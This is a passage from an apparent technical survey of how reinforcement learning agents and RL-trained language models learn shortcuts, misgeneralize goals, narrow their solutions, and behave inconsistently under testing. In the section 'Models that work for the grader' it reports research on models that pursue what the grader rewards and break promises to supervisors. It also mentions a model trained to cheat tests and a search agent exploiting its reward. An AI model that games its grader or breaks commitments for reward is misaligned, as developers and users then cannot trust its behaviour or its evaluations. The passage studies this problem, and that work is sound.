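To test whether ordinary deep networks also relied on the opponent's paddle, Delfosse and colleagues made two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, it stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball and the rules are unchanged in both. With the opponent invisible, the deep agents fell to about the level of random play. They had trained with sticky actions, which evidently hadn't prevented the shortcut.

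Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected, and gave no sign of a problem. A map can show that an object affects the agent's decision without showing how the agent uses it, so changing the game is a better test than inspecting the map.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the frozen opponent on a wider range of agents. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points.

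| Player | Normal opponent | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51, a relative of DQN | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA, built for training on many machines | 9 | 6 |
| PPO that sees only the objects, without background | 18 | 12 |
| Human beginners | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

DQN and PPO usually score far higher than IMPALA, but IMPALA is the only standard algorithm in the table that still wins when the opponent is frozen. The shortcut is therefore common but not inevitable, and removing the background from PPO's input greatly weakened its reliance on the shortcut. The human scores show that a player can adapt well and still be bad at the game.

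### Making games easier

The frozen opponent is one of 224 changes in HackAtari, a test suite that alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stops all the cars.

Failure on an easier version of a game is better evidence of a shortcut than failure on a harder version, which the added difficulty may fully explain. An agent that can no longer cross the road once the traffic has stopped must have learned something other than how to cross roads. Filling in a line segment in Amidar was a similar test, since it also made the game easier.

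To check whether the changes make the games easier, Blüml and colleagues tested people on 15 games with one change each. Each participant practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The paper lists 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 appears to be right.

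Human scores rose sharply on 11 of the 15 games and less sharply on two. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change replaces two banks with police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranges the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms overall, lost more than half of its performance relative to random play on 10 of the 15 games. The other deep agents generally did worse.

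The human results are less reliable than they seem. Only eight or nine people played each game, so the uncertainty ranges are wide, and the ranges for the original and altered versions of Pong, Boxing and Breakout overlap heavily. Everyone played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. A sample of the instructions also shows that players could read about the change, which no agent could.

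IMPALA's ten losses aren't all evidence of shortcuts either. Its published scores fell clearly in nine games. The tenth loss seems to be Bowling, where its score rose from 45 to 62 but random play scored 90. People also did worse in two of the nine, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. In two more, Kangaroo and Seaquest, the change removes the enemies that had supplied most of the agents' points.

Kangaroo has a faulty reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but she can earn more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys, so agents learn to do that. When HackAtari removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, IMPALA's score falls from 6,244 to 0. Nothing stops the agent from climbing to the joey, but it never learned how because punching monkeys earned more points. Delfosse and colleagues got their interpretable agents to finish the level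 by adding a reward for progress towards the joey, which confirms that the original reward was at fault.

### Shortcut or poor adaptation

When a change makes a game easier but the agent's score falls, the agent may have relied on something the change removed, or its network may perform poorly on any unfamiliar image. A lower score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, though Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

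One way to separate them is to make a second change that is just as unfamiliar but leaves the suspected cue alone. HackAtari's results for Breakout include such a pair. When the researchers coloured all the bricks red, PPO's score went from 391 to 413. When they coloured the ball and the player's paddle red, it fell to 4. New colours in themselves did no harm, so the agent must have depended on the original appearance of the ball or the paddle. (This may be a weakness in how it finds objects rather than a shortcut like the one in Pong.)

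Another check is whether the same algorithm can learn the altered game at all. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, an earlier paper on the suite, trained PPO on both the original and the altered games:

| Altered game | PPO trained on the original | PPO trained on the altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, frozen opponent | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 |
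| Kangaroo, no enemies | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 |

PPO can play Pong well against a frozen opponent if it trains against one. On Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, it scores zero even after training on the altered game, which suggests it never finds the reward. Its failure on those two altered games is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from the originals.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' behaviour falls between memorising a sequence and relying on a correlated cue. PPO scored 2,312 in the usual maze, so it can learn either maze about equally well, but what it learns in one helps little in the other. The agents seem to remember a route instead of learning to navigate. Sticky actions don't prevent this, because an agent that can see where it is can follow a remembered route despite the occasional repeated move.

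The case for a shortcut is strongest in Pong, where several kinds of evidence agree. The readable agent's decision tree shows which cue it uses, and scores fall when that cue is removed. Agents trained without seeing the opponent also play well whether or not it is on the screen. For most of the other games, the falls in score show that the agents learned something narrow, but nobody has identified the cue.

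### The coin at the end of the level

A policy that has learned a different goal is easier to spot, because it stays competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The computer generates each level afresh, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

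In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new setting but it earns little reward there because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward.

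An agent that runs to the right and one that runs to the wall would behave identically in these levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell the two apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and its estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The policy had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

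Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. The original levels also varied in layout, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Slightly varying the training levels doesn't always stop an agent from relying on a shortcut. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese that was always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

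In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is wrong, because the reward was correct in every training situation but did not indicate whether the colour or the shape mattered.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish a different goal from mere incompetence. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

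$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first formula gives the probability that an agent pursuing some reward $R$ would produce the trajectory, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights $\eta(R)$. The second does the same for "devices", which are arbitrary rules $d$ for choosing actions without pursuing a goal. If the policy earns little reward in the new setting and the first probability is higher on average, the policy counts as having misgeneralised its goal.

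On a small grid, a policy that went straight to the goal's former location had a calculated 99.99% probability of being an agent. For a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck after starting elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The method therefore separates the two failures on a grid, but the calculation becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so the evidence for CoinRun is still the agent's visible behaviour.

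### Models that work for the grader

Langosco's agents learned substitutes that were specific to one game, but a language model trained on many tasks could learn a more general one, which is to pursue whatever the automatic grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

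As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically. Telling a model in its prompt that the grader wants something else doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training:

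1. They wrote two matching sets of fictional documents. In one, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same coding task, in which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

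After reading that the grader rewards completion, a model that follows the grader should break more promises, while one that follows the leadership should break fewer.

The main experiments used snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

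As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early snapshot keep its promises much more often than before, probably because they mention honesty so much. The difference between the copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The researchers also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. The average preference for the grader's style over that of users or developers rose during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later snapshots were simply absorbing documents better, the effect should have grown in both cases.

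In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests to earn reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This supports the method, since a model trained to exploit graders should be more sensitive to them. The o3 results come from snapshots without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

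Adding variety to the training tasks may not help against reward-seeking the way a few misplaced coins helped in CoinRun. The misplaced coins worked because running to the right stopped earning reward. But a model that does whatever the grader rewards will, by definition, earn full reward in every training task, as long as it guesses correctly what that is.

Variety might even make matters worse. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, and they expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover it and rely on it. Variety could add to this. If a hypothetical model trains for 1,000 episodes on one task, a trick specific to that task and a habit of working out what the grader rewards can each earn reward 1,000 times. If the same 1,000 episodes are split evenly across ten tasks, each specific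 trick can earn reward only 100 times, but the general habit can still earn it 1,000 times.

This is compatible with the CoinRun result, because varied training environments discourage a shortcut or memorised sequence only if it fails in some of them, and reinforce it if it works in all of them.

### When a shortcut is good enough

If the lamp always hangs over the blue door, following it is a good way to deliver parcels. Watching the opponent's paddle in Pong is fine for the same reason. The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so an agent that will only ever play that opponent loses nothing by relying on the paddle's position. Calling this a flaw may just be a complaint that the agent doesn't play as a person would.

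A policy that relies on shortcuts can be good enough for an agent that stays in the setting where it trained. Many good instruments also work by correlation. A fuel gauge, for example, measures the height of a float rather than the fuel itself. But the gauge's designer knows what it relies on and when it will mislead, such as on a steep hill. An evaluator with only an average return doesn't know which coincidences the policy depends on, and so can't judge whether they will last.

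An agent can also avoid the shortcut with very little loss in score. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of their readable Pong agent, it scored 17.5 against the normal opponent, compared with 17.2 before. It could also play when the opponent was invisible.

Whether a shortcut matters also depends on what people conclude from the score. A score of 19 is good evidence that DQN can beat the standard Pong opponent but poor evidence that it can track a moving ball, which someone would want to know before using the same method to train a robot to catch.

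Once engineers know their robot follows the lamp, they can retrain it or make sure someone replaces the bulb. With a reward-seeking language model, it is harder to ensure that seeking reward leads to the intended behaviour. The grader may be absent when the model works for real users, and a flawed grader rewards answers that look correct over answers that are correct. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model may also do well on alignment tests, because those have graders too.

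## What average success hides in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence for narrowing, the other form of degenerate convergence, comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several attempts at a task with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem, and a program rewards each attempt with 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average return is therefore the model's mean success rate. Each update makes the successful attempts more likely.

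### Some attempt or every attempt

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of succeeding at a particular task in one attempt. The mean of $p$ over all tasks is its success rate, or pass@1. Two other measures use repeated attempts at the same task:

$$\text{pass@}k=\operatorname{mean}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]\qquad\text{pass\^{}}k=\operatorname{mean}\big[p^k\big]$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Both are averages over tasks.

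An erratic model, which succeeds half the time at every task, has the same average success rate as a steady model, which always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest.

| | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success (pass@1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.5 |
| pass^8 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

Both models get a return of 1 in half of their attempts and 0 in the other half, so their returns also have the same standard deviation and CVaR. To tell the models apart, an evaluator has to repeat each task and record its results separately.

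Which model is better depends on how people use it. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run the erratic model eight times and keep a version that passes. A company that handles the same few kinds of refund every day without checking the results would do better with the steady model, and could send the tasks that model always fails to a person. Someone who brings a new task each time and tries it once can expect the same success rate from both, so the mean is enough for that user.

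For two attempts, pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice the mean success rate, because $1-(1-p)^2+p^2=2p$. If the mean stays the same, any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. With more attempts the trade-off is no longer exact, but for a given mean, pass@k is still highest and pass^k lowest when $p$ is the same for every task.

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they estimate both measures from $n$ attempts at each task, of which $c$ succeed:

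$$\text{pass@}k\approx1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\qquad\text{pass\^{}}k\approx\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If five of six attempts succeed, the estimate of pass^4 is $5/15$, or about 0.33, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no failure. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives $(5/6)^4\approx0.48$, and this method overestimates consistency on average.

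### How training can narrow a model

GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. The problems from which the model has most to learn therefore provide no reward signal, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

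Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the model uses the first in 40% of its attempts and the second in 10%. Training rewards the first method four times as often, so the model may eventually stop using the second. Its success rate on this problem rises from 50% towards 100%, but it may now fail on a different problem that only the second method can solve.

Attempts that are almost right get no reward either. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recycling Failures* that discarding these attempts also makes the model's outputs less varied. Their method finds the first wrong step in a failed attempt, has a stronger model rewrite the solution from that point, and trains on the result. It raised a score for output diversity by 13.5% compared with GRPO.

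Entropy is the usual measure of variety. If a model uses method $i$ with probability $q_i$, the entropy in bits is $-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$. Four equally likely methods have an entropy of 2 bits. If one method takes 97% of attempts and the other three take 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. The success rate is 100% in both cases if all four methods are correct, so it does not show the loss of variety.

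Researchers often calculate entropy over the next token, the word or part of a word that the model is about to write. This can miss a narrowing in the model's final answers. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), some models had higher average entropy per token after training, meaning they were less predictable from word to word, but lower entropy in their final answers, meaning they converged on fewer answers.

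### Whether training adds anything new

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition. They also tested programming problems and maths problems that included pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

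In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems at several stages:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement in pass@1 and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 was slightly higher after 150 steps than before training, so narrowing isn't an immediate or universal effect of RLVR.

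On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

Lower entropy explains part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large $k$. This fits the idea that training had almost completely removed some solutions, since extra randomness does little to recover a solution whose probability is close to zero.

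One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, using another language model to check the reasoning several times. By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

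Guessing can't fully explain the pattern, however. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a full set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. They also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest maths problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six AIME problems, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues have good evidence that pass@k overstates base models' ability on the AIME, but their results don't rule out narrowing elsewhere.

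Another reply is that most training runs are too short. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project trained a model for much longer than usual and reported lasting gains in coverage, the range of problems the model can solve, on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of task, but plateaus on others. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because coverage kept falling as training went on in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that coverage can rise or fall depending on the training data, the benchmark and the base model.

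Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the falling coverage. Differentiating pass@k for a single problem shows how much a small rise in $p$ is worth:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

This shrinks very quickly as $p$ grows. If one in eight attempts at a problem already succeeds, pass@256 for that problem is practically 1. More training on it can't widen what the model can solve, but can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through its data, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

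They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost a larger number that it had been able to solve, so a falling total had hidden real gains. When they restricted the updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. (GRPO would learn nothing from those problems. This experiment gave failed attempts a reward of −1 without comparing them with the group, so each update made the model less likely to repeat them.)

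A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Its largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, amounts to solving three more of the 30 problems. However, its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's, for example 37.1% against 39.6% on olympiad problems. Stopping after five passes also preserved much of the coverage.

A few solutions from a teacher can help a model solve more problems than reinforcement learning alone does. Cai and colleagues repeatedly identified problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied the new methods, this result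 doesn't show that reward alone can teach them. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

### Where the extra successes come from

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) separated three possible causes of a higher pass@1 in 20 published models. The first, finishing, is completing more answers within the token limit, since an unfinished answer scores zero. The second, reliability, is being right more often in finished answers. The third, reach, is the trained model's gain on problems that the base model finished in all eight attempts and always got wrong, minus the base model's gain on problems that the trained model finished in all eight attempts and always got wrong.

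On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, finishing raised success by an average of 1.7 percentage points, reliability by 2.6 and reach by 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang took more samples or read the answers.

How much of the gain comes from finishing depends heavily on the token limit. Yang picked out problems on which training had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, where the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on those problems. Much of the trained models' advantage at the lower limit came from reaching an answer sooner, though the first comparison alone could be mistaken for evidence of greater knowledge. For a later version of ProRL, one of the 20, finishing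 accounted for the whole gain in physics at its own training limit.

All 20 models started from base models that could already reason at length, so the results may not carry over to simpler base models. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar with a small maths model. The paper examined 29 school-level problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. The base model solved each problem at least once in 64 random attempts.

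These results suggest that RLVR mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. It sometimes adds new ones, and narrowing comes partly from training too long on problems the model can already solve. It is hard to establish how many of these solutions are truly new, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions against treating pass rates at large $k$ as a perfect measure of what a base model can reason out. A base model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so a problem it can occasionally solve may look impossible.

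Narrowing matters to someone who can check many attempts and needs only one to work, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. It also matters to developers who want to continue training, because a model can't earn reward for a solution it no longer tries. It doesn't harm a user who asks each question once and gets a better answer than before.

### Repeating easy questions

If training turns a model that sometimes succeeds into one that nearly always does, pass^k should rise even as pass@k falls. Yue and colleagues saw signs of both. After training, more problems had success rates close to 100%, but more also had a rate of zero, so the model's results varied less between attempts at the same problem.

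Current models are still not fully consistent, even on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model answered each question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

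The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. On the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures are better than they would be if mistakes were spread randomly across attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly, and if every attempt had that chance of success, it would get 16 in a row only about 70% of the time. Its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so repeating a question hardly changed the outcome. GPT-6 Luna was much less consistent, with a pass@1 of 74.8%, a pass@4 of 85.4% and a pass^4 of 60.9%. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model failed every time, and the rest came from questions it failed only sometimes.

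Small changes to a question exposed failures that repeating it would have missed. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure, the model failed only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its near-copies. As with the edited boards in Amidar, success at one version of a task did not guarantee success at a slightly different one.

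Average success still put the models in nearly the right order, but it understated the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on 16 in a row. Refusals, which count as failures here, account for part of that, and some widening is inevitable when one mistake in 16 attempts is enough to fail.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so failure rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. The study tested finished commercial models without comparing them to versions from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency came from that training.

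### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Inconsistency is more serious when a model acts on the world instead of answering a question. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The model talks to a simulated customer, uses software tools and has to follow company policy. A program then checks whether the model made the right changes to the database and no others. Each model tried every task 20 times.

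Three of the 18 models differed much more in consistency than in average success:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 was about 9 points ahead of Kimi-K3 on average success but about 30 points ahead on the share of tasks it completed every time. Qwen3.8-27B was rather erratic. It succeeded in about half of its attempts and at least once on 89.35% of tasks, but it completed only 10.93% of them every time. Retrying is a poor remedy for this kind of work because a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong customer. Many failed attempts made valid changes to the database and ended without an error message, so a supervisor who checked only for error messages would have missed them.

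Other tests of agents show the same pattern. In *E-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K3 had the highest average success, 73.79%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.62% of tasks (pass@3), but in all three attempts on only 58.82% (pass^3). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, of 24 tasks with at least one success in repeated runs, only 12 had a success every time. When it repeated tasks with recorded scores, earlier successes tended to get worse and earlier failures tended to get better. These changes almost cancelled out, and the average over all tasks rose by no more than 0.03 for any model. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have concluded that the results were stable.

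Accuracy and consistency often improve together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found this pattern in a small comparison of five coding agents, and the three models in the table rank in the same order on both measures. But the paper also points out that two agents with the same average accuracy can differ substantially in consistency.

Pass^k can also be too strict. A model with a 99% chance of success at every task has a pass^100 of only about 37%, even though it rarely fails. The number of attempts, k, should reflect how many times the user will repeat a task before anyone checks the results.

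### Right answers for different reasons

Two models with the same success rate on every task may still succeed in different ways. Suppose two search agents, which answer questions by looking things up, both get the same 60 out of 100 questions right. The first reads the documents it finds and bases its answer on them. The second guesses from memory and runs a search only because the task requires one. A reward based on the final answer is the same for both agents, much as it is for a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do the task.

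An evaluator could tell the search agent that relies on documents from the one that guesses by replacing a key document with one that gives a different answer. Only the agent that relies on documents should change its answer. The difference matters when a fact has changed since the model's training, or when a user follows a citation to check a claim. But relying on documents isn't always better, because an agent that believes whatever it reads is easier to mislead with a false page.

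Rewarding good behaviour directly is difficult. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a search agent on a small budget. Without rewards for behaviour, the agent made many unnecessary tool calls. Verma then combined several rewards, but the agent learned to exploit the combination, so Verma made the additional rewards depend on a correct answer. In one training run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

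Maths models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. RLVR tends to favour sound reasoning because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often, but it rewards a flawed argument just as much when the answer is right. Suppose a model produces equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments, and the sound ones give the right answer 90% of the time and the flawed ones 30%. A quarter of the rewarded attempts will then contain flawed reasoning. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

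A wrong final answer can also hide correct work. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 cases, mostly among the smallest models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. These cases score zero, just as complete failures do, although the remedy is probably different.

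Separate test questions don't necessarily reveal such differences. Training on a benchmark's practice questions can produce nearly the same score as training on the test questions, so the two sets are too alike for the test to show much about how a model handles new situations. A model with an excellent score can still struggle when problems become harder, come from a different source or contradict a familiar fact. Kelly and colleagues saw a simple case of this in about 8% of wrong answers, where the model missed a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

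A small test can also rank models unreliably. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 questions changed when the test grew to 500. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error of the success rate is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500. The smaller test therefore can't reliably separate models that differ by a few points, and it doesn't show how they reached their answers.

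## Measuring which states a policy has been tested in

Running more tests helps only if they put the policy in situations it hasn't already faced. State coverage measures this, but researchers use the term for both policy coverage, which is how wide a range of states the policy visits when it runs normally, and test coverage, which is how much of the relevant state space a set of tests has reached.

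### Roaming widely and testing widely

The simplest measure of policy coverage is the number of different states the policy visits. Another is the entropy of its occupancy, which is higher when the policy spreads its time more evenly over more states. CliffWalking has 38 squares outside the cliff, and the path along the cliff's edge uses 14 of them. An agent that spends equal time in each of those 14 has an entropy of about 3.8 bits. An agent that wandered evenly over all 38 would have about 5.2 bits but would be much worse at reaching the goal.

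An efficient policy may rightly visit few states, and coverage often falls as a policy improves, so low policy coverage is not necessarily a flaw. But it limits what an evaluator can learn from ordinary runs. For example, a thousand noiseless runs along the edge give no evidence about how the policy behaves on the other 24 squares.

Low test coverage means that evidence is missing, but it gives no reason to think that the policy fails in the untested states. High test coverage is only modest reassurance, because one success in a region doesn't show that the policy succeeds throughout it. Measuring test coverage also requires deciding which states are relevant. Relay evaluation raises test coverage by starting the policy in states that other agents reached, but it doesn't change the policy's coverage in normal running.

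A tester usually chooses only the starting state, and the policy's actions determine the rest of the test. This makes it easy to confuse the spread of starting states with the range of states the policy visits. Suppose two walking robots start from the same 100 awkward poses. One returns to its usual gait within a few steps, while the other staggers for the whole episode. The staggering robot passes through more states, so its tests appear to have better coverage, although the starting poses were identical. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reporting the spread of starting states separately.

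### Counting states in a continuous space

A robot's position and speed almost never repeat exactly, so counting distinct states is useful only if similar ones count as the same. The usual solution is to group similar states using a grid. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which introduces the testing tool CureFuzz, divides each dimension of the state into a fixed number of bins and treats each grid cell as one state.

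Coverage on a grid depends on the size of the bins. The same few tests may cover every cell with two bins per dimension but almost none with a thousand. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The observation for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, has 24 numbers at each step, so ten bins per dimension give $10^{24}$ cells. A million steps of testing could reach at most a million of them.

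*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists some less demanding measures. One is whether the tests reach the boundaries of the state space. Another is how many combinations of values they cover for each pair of dimensions. BipedalWalker has 276 pairs of dimensions, so dividing each dimension into ten bins gives 27,600 cells. Tests could realistically cover most of these, but they might still miss a fall that happens only when the robot is moving fast, leaning forward and on one leg.

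Exact counting can work in simple games, where the same screen comes up often. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a suite of varied tests for Space Invaders covered 30.7 unique observations per test case, compared with about 2.3 for another suite. Thousands of tests can evidently repeat the same few situations. In Breakout, the two suites covered about the same number of unique observations per test case.

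The states of a language-model agent include text, so there is no limit to how many there could be. *AgentAssay* (2026) groups them into a finite number of abstract states and converts the number observed, $n$, into a score:

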